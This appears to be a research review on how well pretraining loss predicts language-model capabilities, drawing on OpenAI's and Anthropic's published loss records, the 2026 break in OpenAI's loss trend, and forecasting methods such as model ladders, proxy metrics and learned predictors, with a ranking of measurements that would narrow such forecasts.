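The token weights helped greatly on every benchmark except HellaSwag. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of ordinary text, so ordinary loss may already measure most of what it requires. For BBH, the reasoning benchmark, the heaviest weights fell on tokens that a model could predict only by combining information from earlier in the text.

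Differences between the models tested may explain why the poor results for loss on right answers seem to conflict with the common curve that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found. The models behind that curve shared a design and a tokenizer, whereas Ge and colleagues combined models from many developers, including versions fine-tuned for chat. Ge and colleagues think differences in training data distort the loss on the answers, so the common curve may hold only for models that are otherwise very similar.

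The method can also overfit. On MMLU, the typical error was about 0.5 percentage points for the models used to find the weights and 3.8 points for the larger test models. The method fits a weight for every token using only a few dozen models, so some of the weights probably reflect quirks of those models.

In a second test, Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH, so compute alone could not have predicted both. The weighted loss predicted scores in the test series with typical errors of 2.5 to 6.4 points, but the researchers had used early checkpoints from both series to fit the weights. The test therefore shows that a forecaster can track scores during a training run on a new mixture after seeing its early checkpoints, which is easier than predicting them before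 the run starts.

All six benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and Ge and colleagues leave harder and more subjective tasks to future work. They also took the token losses from existing models. Forecasting the performance of an untrained model would also require a scaling law for the weighted loss that holds for that model's training data.

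## Models with the same loss and different capability

Du and colleagues found that the assumption that equal loss means equal ability held up in their experiments, and they saw a similar relation in two published model families, LLaMA and Pythia. But all of these models had only been pretrained. The models people use have also been post-trained, and until late 2026 few outsiders could check the assumption on the strongest of them because developers kept the losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic then published their losses within two weeks of each other.

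### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards (a base model is a model as it stands after pretraining). OpenAI measured every loss on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training. It used private code because public benchmark questions often leak into training data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

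Pachocki paired some of the losses with capabilities. The table follows a summary on a Chinese news site, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning, or working through a problem in writing before answering |
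| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | New abilities, for which nobody has tests yet |

The argument for using loss begins with compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10 bits, which would make the same code files 16% smaller when compressed. To compress text that well, a model has to learn whatever regularities produced it, including how programs work and what their programmers were trying to do. Pachocki sees developers' other methods, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, mostly as ways to use the intelligence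 that this process creates.

Loss also has practical advantages. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange between the two companies, lists several that Pachocki relies on. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky.

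But the table maps loss to capability only very loosely. It has no scores, and Pachocki matched the capabilities to the losses after seeing what the models could do. thezvi quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Someone who had seen only the first two rows in 2023 could not have derived the third. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is easier to defend as a general expectation of continued progress than as a prediction about any particular ability.

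Nobody knows how much of an improvement a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would be, either. Pachocki concedes that the loss floor for this text is unknown and that small reductions near it could bring large gains. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the distance to a floor of 0.60, but only 15% of the distance to a floor of 0.30.

### The break in early 2026

Two days later, Cotra and Denain published the analysis behind the rates given earlier, 0.022 a year and then 0.156. They fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's losses by date, with a break in February 2026, after which loss fell 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest, unreleased model from the fit. 机器之心 reports a range of roughly 4 to 10 times for the speedup.

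The second segment is fitted to at most six of the 13 models, because at least seven came out before 2026: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2. If the segments meet at the break, the fit has four constants (a height, two slopes and a date), so the steep slope is much less certain than the slope of a single line through all 13 points would be.

The first segment is also an average of two quite different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. Without GPT-3.5, the early slope would be flatter and the speedup would look larger.

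The choice of slope greatly affects when Pachocki's window would arrive. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, later models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching those losses would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years, respectively.

Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. Pachocki thinks that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining methods, and expects that an avalanche of basic advances could come as early as 2027. If AI is already responsible for part of the break, the rate could stay high or rise further. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR for leaving out a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research,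 and quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless another is shown to be better. If the faster rate comes from catching up, it should fall once the backlog is gone.

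Anthropic's losses lend gw some support. By 机器之心's account, they fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. That is roughly twice as fast, or one and a half times as fast counting only released models. Anthropic's progress also sped up in 2026, then, but by much less than a factor of seven. Proportionally, the two companies' losses fell at similar rates in 2026, by a little under a fifth a year for Anthropic and about a fifth for OpenAI. Much of the difference between Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of seven therefore comes from OpenAI's slow period.

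More data could help separate the explanations. Cotra has called on other companies to publish their losses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of date. On that plot, the recent models' losses would lie near the old trend if OpenAI had mainly used much more compute, and below it if OpenAI had found better methods.

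### The same loss, 22 index points apart

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses and with scores on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The scores put loss and finished capability side by side:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
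| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Epoch AI's index differ by 22 points. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with a slope of 0.21 on the index, a 22-point gain would multiply the odds of success by about 100. A model that solved 10% of the puzzles before the gain would solve about 92% after it. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3.

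Across those four models, the correlation between loss and index is 0.08, so the loss would have been almost no help in predicting the score. Kaplan chose them to make this point, and a wider selection that included GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026 would show a strong relation. But a forecaster working between mid-2024 and early 2025 would have been looking at this part of the record. thezvi notes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

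Kaplan still thinks highly of loss for research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Kaplan also considers it a much better guide than training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the strongest of their time, because methods had improved so quickly.

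### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A base model might solve a hard mathematics problem once in a hundred tries, when it happens to write out the steps and notice a mistake. After reinforcement learning, it might write out the steps and notice its mistakes nearly every time. Developers measure the published losses before this stage, so those losses don't reflect the change.

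According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, which means it doesn't lower the loss either. The loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the next token of someone else's text, with no reasoning in between, whereas a benchmark score may depend on thousands of tokens that the model wrote before answering.

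Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Pachocki's view is close to this. If this view is right, o3 and GPT-4o had similar potential, o3 was better because it used more of that potential, and a model with a lower loss has more potential to use.

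Kaplan's table can't rule out that loss determines how good a model could become. GPT-4.5 scored below o3, but it lacked o3's reinforcement learning and might well have scored higher than o3 with it. Even if loss does set a model's limit, a forecaster has to predict the finished model's score, which requires an assumption about how close post-training will bring the model to that limit.

The gains also vary by task. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2 when reasoning models arrived, although progress sped up on the other measures it studied. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on such restricted conditions. If so, post-training can raise scores on one benchmark and leave those on another almost unchanged, so it doesn't just move every model up the same curve.

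### Two breaks at different times

The records of loss and capability each show a change of pace, but the changes are nearly two years apart. If capability followed loss, a change in the pace of one should show up in the other.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the first acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster. Progress on METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024. OpenAI's training losses were almost flat at the time. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, but cautions that developers began using more compute per answer in the same months, so the effects are hard to separate.

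The second change is the break in OpenAI's losses in February 2026. Neither Epoch AI's index nor MCI, METR's own capability index, sped up by anything close to a factor of seven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use MCI to track abilities relevant to AI research, but they warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so an index might miss part of an acceleration.

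On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that the mismatch may also arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model produces while working on a task (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

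An invented example shows how this could work. Two models have these index scores when they answer at once and when they may write 100 times as much:

| | Answering at once | Gain from each tenfold increase in output | With 100 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, higher loss | 130 | 10 | 150 |
| Newer model, lower loss | 140 | 6 | 152 |

The newer model is 10 points ahead when both answer immediately, which is the condition closest to what loss measures. With the longer output that benchmarks usually allow, its lead is only 2 points. Loss could therefore fall steeply while the index rises only modestly. In 2024 and 2025, models learned to use long outputs, which could explain why their scores rose while loss stayed flat.

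If the hypothesis is correct, predicting capability from loss also requires knowing the amount of output. A curve fitted to scores from short answers could predict those scores quite well and still fail to predict performance on tasks where a model works for hours.

### Why two companies' losses can't share a graph

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4. The losses can't be compared because each company used its own code and units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. Comparing the index scores isn't quite fair either, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public.

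The difference in units alone could produce a gap this large, because loss per character is about a quarter of loss per token. Even after conversion to the same unit, the two losses would still be measured on different bodies of code.

Differences in tokenizers can also distort loss comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens cover 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on GPT-4's scale. The published losses would then look flat between the two models despite an improvement of about 0.05, which is more than the published difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The tokenizer change wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which came after it.

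Loss on code may not represent loss on other text, either. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, because they did not want to assume that loss on one kind carries over to the rest.

Developers can also change a model's loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and evaluation text whose format differs from the training text. Each could raise the measured loss while leaving performance after reinforcement learning about the same. Kaplan offers this as an objection to a limit on loss, since a developer close to the limit would have a motive to make such changes and customers wouldn't notice. The changes also matter to forecasters, because even a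 routine change of method, made with no intent to mislead, could move a model off the curve relating loss to capability.

### Holding post-training fixed

Anthropic's recent models provide a rough test of whether loss still predicts capability when post-training stays the same. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven of them:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
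| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (September) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Here the correlation between loss and the index is −0.95, and a straight line through the seven models rises by 5.6 index points for each 0.01 drop in loss. A line fitted to the first six models also does well in a backtest, predicting 184.8 for the November model, only 1.5 points too low.

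However, the date predicts the score just as well. A line fitted to the same six scores by month, without any losses, predicts 185.7 for November. Anthropic was improving both its pretraining and its post-training over these months, so the slope of 5.6 attributes gains from both to loss. The loss forecast also has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, which includes no improvement over Fable 5.2.

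Comparing models from the same period removes some of the effect of changes in post-training over time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are the best pair to compare because they entered post-training in the same batch.

| Comparison | Drop in loss | Rise in index | Rise per 0.01 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and the August unreleased model | 0.010 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
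| Opus 5.5 and the September unreleased model | 0.012 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

In all three pairs, the model with the lower loss scores higher, but by well under 5.6 points per 0.01 of loss. If these smaller slopes are right, a 0.02 drop in loss with unchanged post-training would add between 2 and 7 points, whereas the line through all seven models gives 11.

Three pairs are weak evidence, particularly since two of them share a model. Index scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than any difference in the table. The unreleased models may have had less complete post-training than the released ones, which would make the effect of loss look smaller than it is.

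The earlier Claude models suggest a similar answer. From June 2024 to February 2025, the three Sonnet models gained about 10 points, or 1.3 a month, with no change in loss. Fable 5 came out 16 months after the last of them, with a loss 0.029 lower and a score 29 points higher. If post-training and other improvements had continued to add 1.3 points a month, they would account for 21 of those points, and the lower loss would account for the other 8, or about 3 points per 0.01 reduction in loss. There is no particular reason to think the monthly gain stayed constant, so this is only a consistency check.

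A larger test used open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's index rise over time when the base model's loss stays the same. These scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So when the best open-weight models gain 10 points, models with an unchanged loss gain about 5. Ivanov got similar results with loss measured on code, web text or a mixture, which suggests that the choice of text matters less for this question than Magnusson and colleagues' concern might imply.

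Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if those companies agreed to limit loss. Kaplan expects such a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Capability at a given loss would then rise faster than before, and a curve fitted to earlier models would underestimate the new ones' capability.

Forecasters could instead predict the best score that any developer will achieve with a given pretraining effort. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for training compute, using thousands of public models. Models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities after post-training, but the highest reliably attainable score followed an S-curve that remained stable over time for most tasks. The exception was mathematical reasoning, which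 is also well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers.

If post-training is held fixed, lower loss probably means higher capability, but the records don't show how much higher. A developer that applies the same post-training to two of its own base models can use their losses to predict which will be stronger. For a model two years away, a forecast from loss alone is better read as a rough minimum that assumes today's post-training. By Ivanov's estimate, about half of the improvement over those two years would come from changes loss doesn't measure.

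## Which measurements would narrow the forecast

Loss on general text leaves out much of what determines a finished model's scores, so researchers have tried adding other measurements, such as the loss on a benchmark's own answers, scores from the start of the target model's training, and how well a model follows worked solutions. These additions can reduce forecast error on existing benchmarks, but some take far more resources than others, and nobody has shown that they work for tasks that every current model fails.

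### Loss on the right answers

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores on individual benchmarks with little compute. They made predictions for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They used a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

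They used task loss instead of loss on general text. Task loss is the loss on the right answer to each question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each benchmark, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the small models' task losses. They then fitted a logistic curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints and one artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. The artificial point keeps the curve reasonable at high accuracy, where the small models provide no data, but using it assumes that the benchmark has no faulty questions.

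The table compares these forecasts with ones based on ordinary loss on C4 web text. Errors are in percentage points, with the 7-billion-parameter model first.

| Benchmark | Error using task loss | Error using loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.1 and 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 and 2.1 | 3.7 and 4.7 |
| PIQA, a test of physical common sense | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.2 |
| SIQA | 1.2 and 1.7 | 3.7 and 4.7 |
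| Commonsense QA | 3.1 and 3.5 | 4.2 and 5.2 |
| OpenBook QA | 5.2 and 3.7 | 1.0 and 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 and 10.0 | 1.0 and 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 and 11.1 | 0.9 and 2.5 |

Forecasts that used task loss were within about 2 points of the actual scores on the first four benchmarks. The MMLU result is a success because the forecast had to extrapolate from roughly 40%, the fitted formulas' value for the largest ladder model, to the targets' scores of about 50%. On the two ARC tests, the ladder predicted too high a task loss and therefore too low a score.

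Averaged over all eight benchmarks, ordinary loss had slightly smaller errors than task loss, at 2.0 and 3.5 points against 3.8 and 4.2. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as a general rule, because MMLU and HellaSwag have far more questions than the other benchmarks, so their results are less likely to be luck, and because web text may not resemble other tasks as closely. That argument is reasonable, but the forecaster still has to choose which loss to use. Someone who picked the better loss for each benchmark after seeing the errors could report average errors of 1.2 and 2.1 points without having predicted anything better.

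The MMLU error also rose from under 1 point to about 6 points when the ladder used 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute instead of 3.2%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the small ones for longer.

All these scores come from comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves. When the prompt lists the options and the model has to choose a letter, small models only guess, so their results give no curve to extrapolate. To forecast MMLU in that format, Bhagia and colleagues needed checkpoints from the first half of the smaller target's training run and the first quarter of the larger one's. With those checkpoints, the errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points. The two targets also had different accuracy at the same task loss, even though they were trained on the same data.

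### Scores from the start of a run

Once the target model is in training, a forecast can also use its early scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does this with a small neural network trained on the score histories of 144 public training runs. The network predicts the benchmark scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted to each task.

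The comparison favored the logistic curve by giving it the true loss at each later checkpoint, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but disadvantaged it by leaving out the new run's early scores. Those scores account for most of the network's improvement over the curve, since a version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of it. The result is therefore mainly evidence that a model's early scores on a task help predict its later ones, and those early scores don't exist before the run begins.

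Small errors are also less impressive when scores barely vary. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curve and 2.0 for the network. The network's intervals are perhaps more useful to a forecaster than its accuracy, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%.

The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on model families with different data, sizes and designs as on new random seeds of the models it was fitted to. All the tasks were classification, so the results may not apply to writing code or working as an agent.

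Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have a model read a worked solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the next step when it sees the previous ones. Each proxy metric is a weighted average over the solution:

proxy = Σ(wₜ · mₜ) / Σwₜ

Here mₜ is a measurement at token t, such as whether the actual token is among the model's five most likely tokens, and wₜ is a weight, which might be larger for rare tokens. Ten measurements and eight weightings give 80 proxies.

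Patel and colleagues tested the proxies on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and compared the curves' predictions with the actual scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. They chose a proxy for each benchmark using only those early checkpoints. Over ten benchmarks, the proxy-based predictions had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

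The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBook QA it was off by 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exact. Patel (2026) notes in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that the method also needs some early benchmark scores. A complete forecast would have to predict both the proxy and the score. In a separate test on harder reasoning benchmarks, the proxies followed a power law over a fourfold range of compute, but Patel and colleagues didn't show that accuracy on those benchmarks could be extrapolated too.

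The proxies did better at ranking 18 finished models from several families on reasoning benchmarks. Their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Choosing between models only requires getting the order right, but a good ranking doesn't establish that the predicted scores would be accurate.

### Whether the relation lasts

Ladders and proxies predict a model whose training recipe is already settled. Forecasts several years ahead also depend on whether an old curve still describes new models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests this. It fits an S-curve to the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed, then checks whether 98% of the next period's models also stay below the curve. The four periods ran up to March 2025, and the last three covered three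 months each.

On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. New models exceeded the curve more often on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. This criterion is weak because at 96%, twice as many models as intended are above the curve, and a curve that was far too high would still pass with 100%. A second measure addresses this by penalising a curve for being too far from the scores. On this measure, the S-curve did about 21% better than a constant that ignores compute.

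The tests also covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so they measure how well the relation held over time, but not whether it extends to other amounts of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so a curve from the first period would have been useless for forecasting scores in the last.

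If training recipes keep improving, the release date may be a better predictor than compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, divided 38 models into four groups by date and predicted each later group from the ones before it. Their best method extrapolated a general ability score by date and converted it into a benchmark score. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 points, compared with 11.9 when predicting directly from compute. But a forecast by date assumes developers will keep improving their models at the same pace.

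| Design | What the forecaster needs | Distance to the target | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | First fifth of the target's run, many earlier runs | Up to 5 times the compute | 2.0 |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Worked solutions, early part of the target's run | 18 times | 2.4 |
| Ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | 16 small models | 80 and 200 times the largest small model | 3.8 and 4.2 |
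| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Small models, solutions, a stronger teacher | 1,000 times the largest small model | Under 3, on one benchmark |
| Attainable score (*Prescriptive Scaling*) | Scores and compute of thousands of models | No extrapolation in compute, about three months in time | Not comparable |
| Release date (Pimpale and colleagues) | Dates and scores of earlier models | The next group of models | 8.2 |

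In the first three rows, the error grows with the distance, as expected, although the benchmarks differ. Of those three, a developer could use only the ladder before starting to train the target.

### Tasks that no current model can do

These tests mostly use tasks on which the available models had already made some progress. Bhagia and colleagues left two benchmarks out of the main forecast because their results were too noisy, and avoided the answer format that small models can't handle. Like the filtering in Gadre and colleagues' work and in Clustering-On-Difficulty, these choices exclude the cases most similar to tasks that no current model can do.

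A score of zero puts very little constraint on a curve. Suppose that the strongest model available has a loss of 2.4 and fails all 500 questions on a test. Its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because a model with that rate would fail all 500 about 5% of the time. Both of these logistic curves are consistent with the result:

| Steepness | Midpoint | Score at a loss of 2.4 | Score at a loss of 2.1 |
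|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 0.5% | 69% |

A curve on which the score never rises would also fit. The forecaster might estimate the steepness from benchmarks with a known curve, but steepness varies even among similar benchmarks. In Bhagia and colleagues' fits, it ranges from 2.2 for Commonsense QA to 12.7 for HellaSwag. A forecast that worked on both wouldn't determine the steepness for a third task.

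The probability a model assigns to a reference solution can reveal differences between models that all score zero on a task, but a difficult task often has many other correct solutions, which this probability doesn't measure. A model may also assign high probability to each later step of a solution when given the earlier ones, yet be unable to produce the first step. In that case, the measured probability could lead forecasters to think the model is close to solving the task when it isn't.

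Like hints, task loss and proxy metrics require a known solution. In the main tests of proxy metrics, the "expert" solutions came from other AI models. People would have to write them for tasks that people can do and models can't. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect unsaturated benchmarks with verified solutions to become increasingly hard to build.

Old models could provide a stricter backtest. A researcher would choose a past date, collect tasks on which every model then available had failed, and forecast the loss at which models would begin to succeed on each. The tasks would have to include some that models still can't do, because otherwise a method that always predicted early success would seem more accurate than it is.

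### A dataset that would constrain the mapping

A dataset that tested all six premises behind a forecast from loss would contain:

1. Tasks fixed before anyone fits a curve, and drawn at random from a stated population, such as all the bug reports that a company resolved in one year. They test whether the chosen tasks represent the capability.
2. The probability of the right and wrong answers to each question, or of several verified solutions when the task is open-ended. They test whether the curve keeps its shape, because they can show movement before the score leaves zero.
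3. Several runs of each small model with different random seeds. They test whether the models are numerous enough to fix the constants, and how precisely the forecaster can predict loss.
4. At least one model close to the target in compute. It tests both the loss prediction and the shape of the curve outside the range of the small models.
5. Models trained on at least two data recipes, with loss measured on the same text. They test whether a change of training data would move the curve.
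6. Scores for the same models before and after post-training. They test whether capability depends on loss alone.

Random sampling matters because a few favorable benchmarks can make a method look much better than it is. In the ladder experiment, the average error was about 1 point on the first four benchmarks in the table and about 7 points on the other four. Publishing only the first four would have greatly understated the error to expect on a new benchmark.

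Repeated runs reduced the average forecast error in van Adrichem and colleagues' main experiment from 10.2 points with one seed for each amount of compute to 3.3 points with up to three. The small models also need careful tuning, because repeating runs doesn't correct for bad tuning. When Lourie and colleagues chose training settings at random for their 2026 experiments, only 7.9% of the settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model.

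Checkpoints from a single run can replace some of the repeated runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied between these runs also tended to vary between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Checking this variation can therefore help a forecaster spot noisy benchmarks without training more models, but it can't show whether a run with another seed would have failed to learn the task at all.

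Estimating how much data recipes vary requires at least two recipes, and two provide only one difference to estimate from. If the shifts between recipes follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the average shift extends 12.7 standard errors each way with two recipes, but only 2.8 with five.

Researchers comparing a model before and after post-training should also record the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with a simple set of tools, while the best public system known to use the model scored 62.2%. The effect of post-training also depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, so one correction for all tasks wouldn't work.

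### What to measure first

The table ranks the six measurements by how much error they might remove relative to the compute they need. That compute is given as a share of the compute needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the ladder experiment, except in the last row, which uses Gadre and colleagues' target.

| Rank | Measurement | Extra training compute | Evidence of the error at stake |
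|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer probabilities | None | Proxy metrics reduced the average error from 5.9 points to 2.4 |
| 2 | Tasks fixed in advance | None | Errors of about 1 and 7 points on two halves of one set of benchmarks |
| 3 | Scores before and after post-training | None, if the developer kept the base models | 22 index points between GPT-4o and o3, at almost the same loss |
| 4 | Two more runs of the eight smallest ladder models (by parameters) | 0.2% | Extra seeds reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3 |
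| 5 | A second ladder on different data | 1.3% | A shift of 12 points in the earlier invented example |
| 6 | A model nearer the target | 4% or more | About 5 points for one of Gadre and colleagues' datasets, almost nothing for another |

This order is a judgement, since the evidence comes from different experiments and one row relies on an invented example. Each measurement could plausibly change a forecast by several points, so the order mostly follows the training compute required, which ranges from none to at least 4% of the target's. Post-training might deserve first place for forecasts about finished products, but it is third because measuring the effect of today's methods doesn't show how much they will improve.

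Measurements that need no training can still take a lot of money or compute. Sampling real tasks may mean paying professionals to write solutions and check answers. Running the benchmarks takes compute, but testing only an informative subset of models can reduce the amount. *Prescriptive Scaling* recovered nearly the same curves this way with about 20% of the compute for a full evaluation, and with 5% for two of the benchmarks.

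The ranking changes when all the small models score zero on a task. More seeds or a second ladder would probably add more zeros. Answer probabilities would still come first because they take so little compute to collect, but a model near the target would move up to second because it might be the only measurement that could show whether the score had begun to rise.
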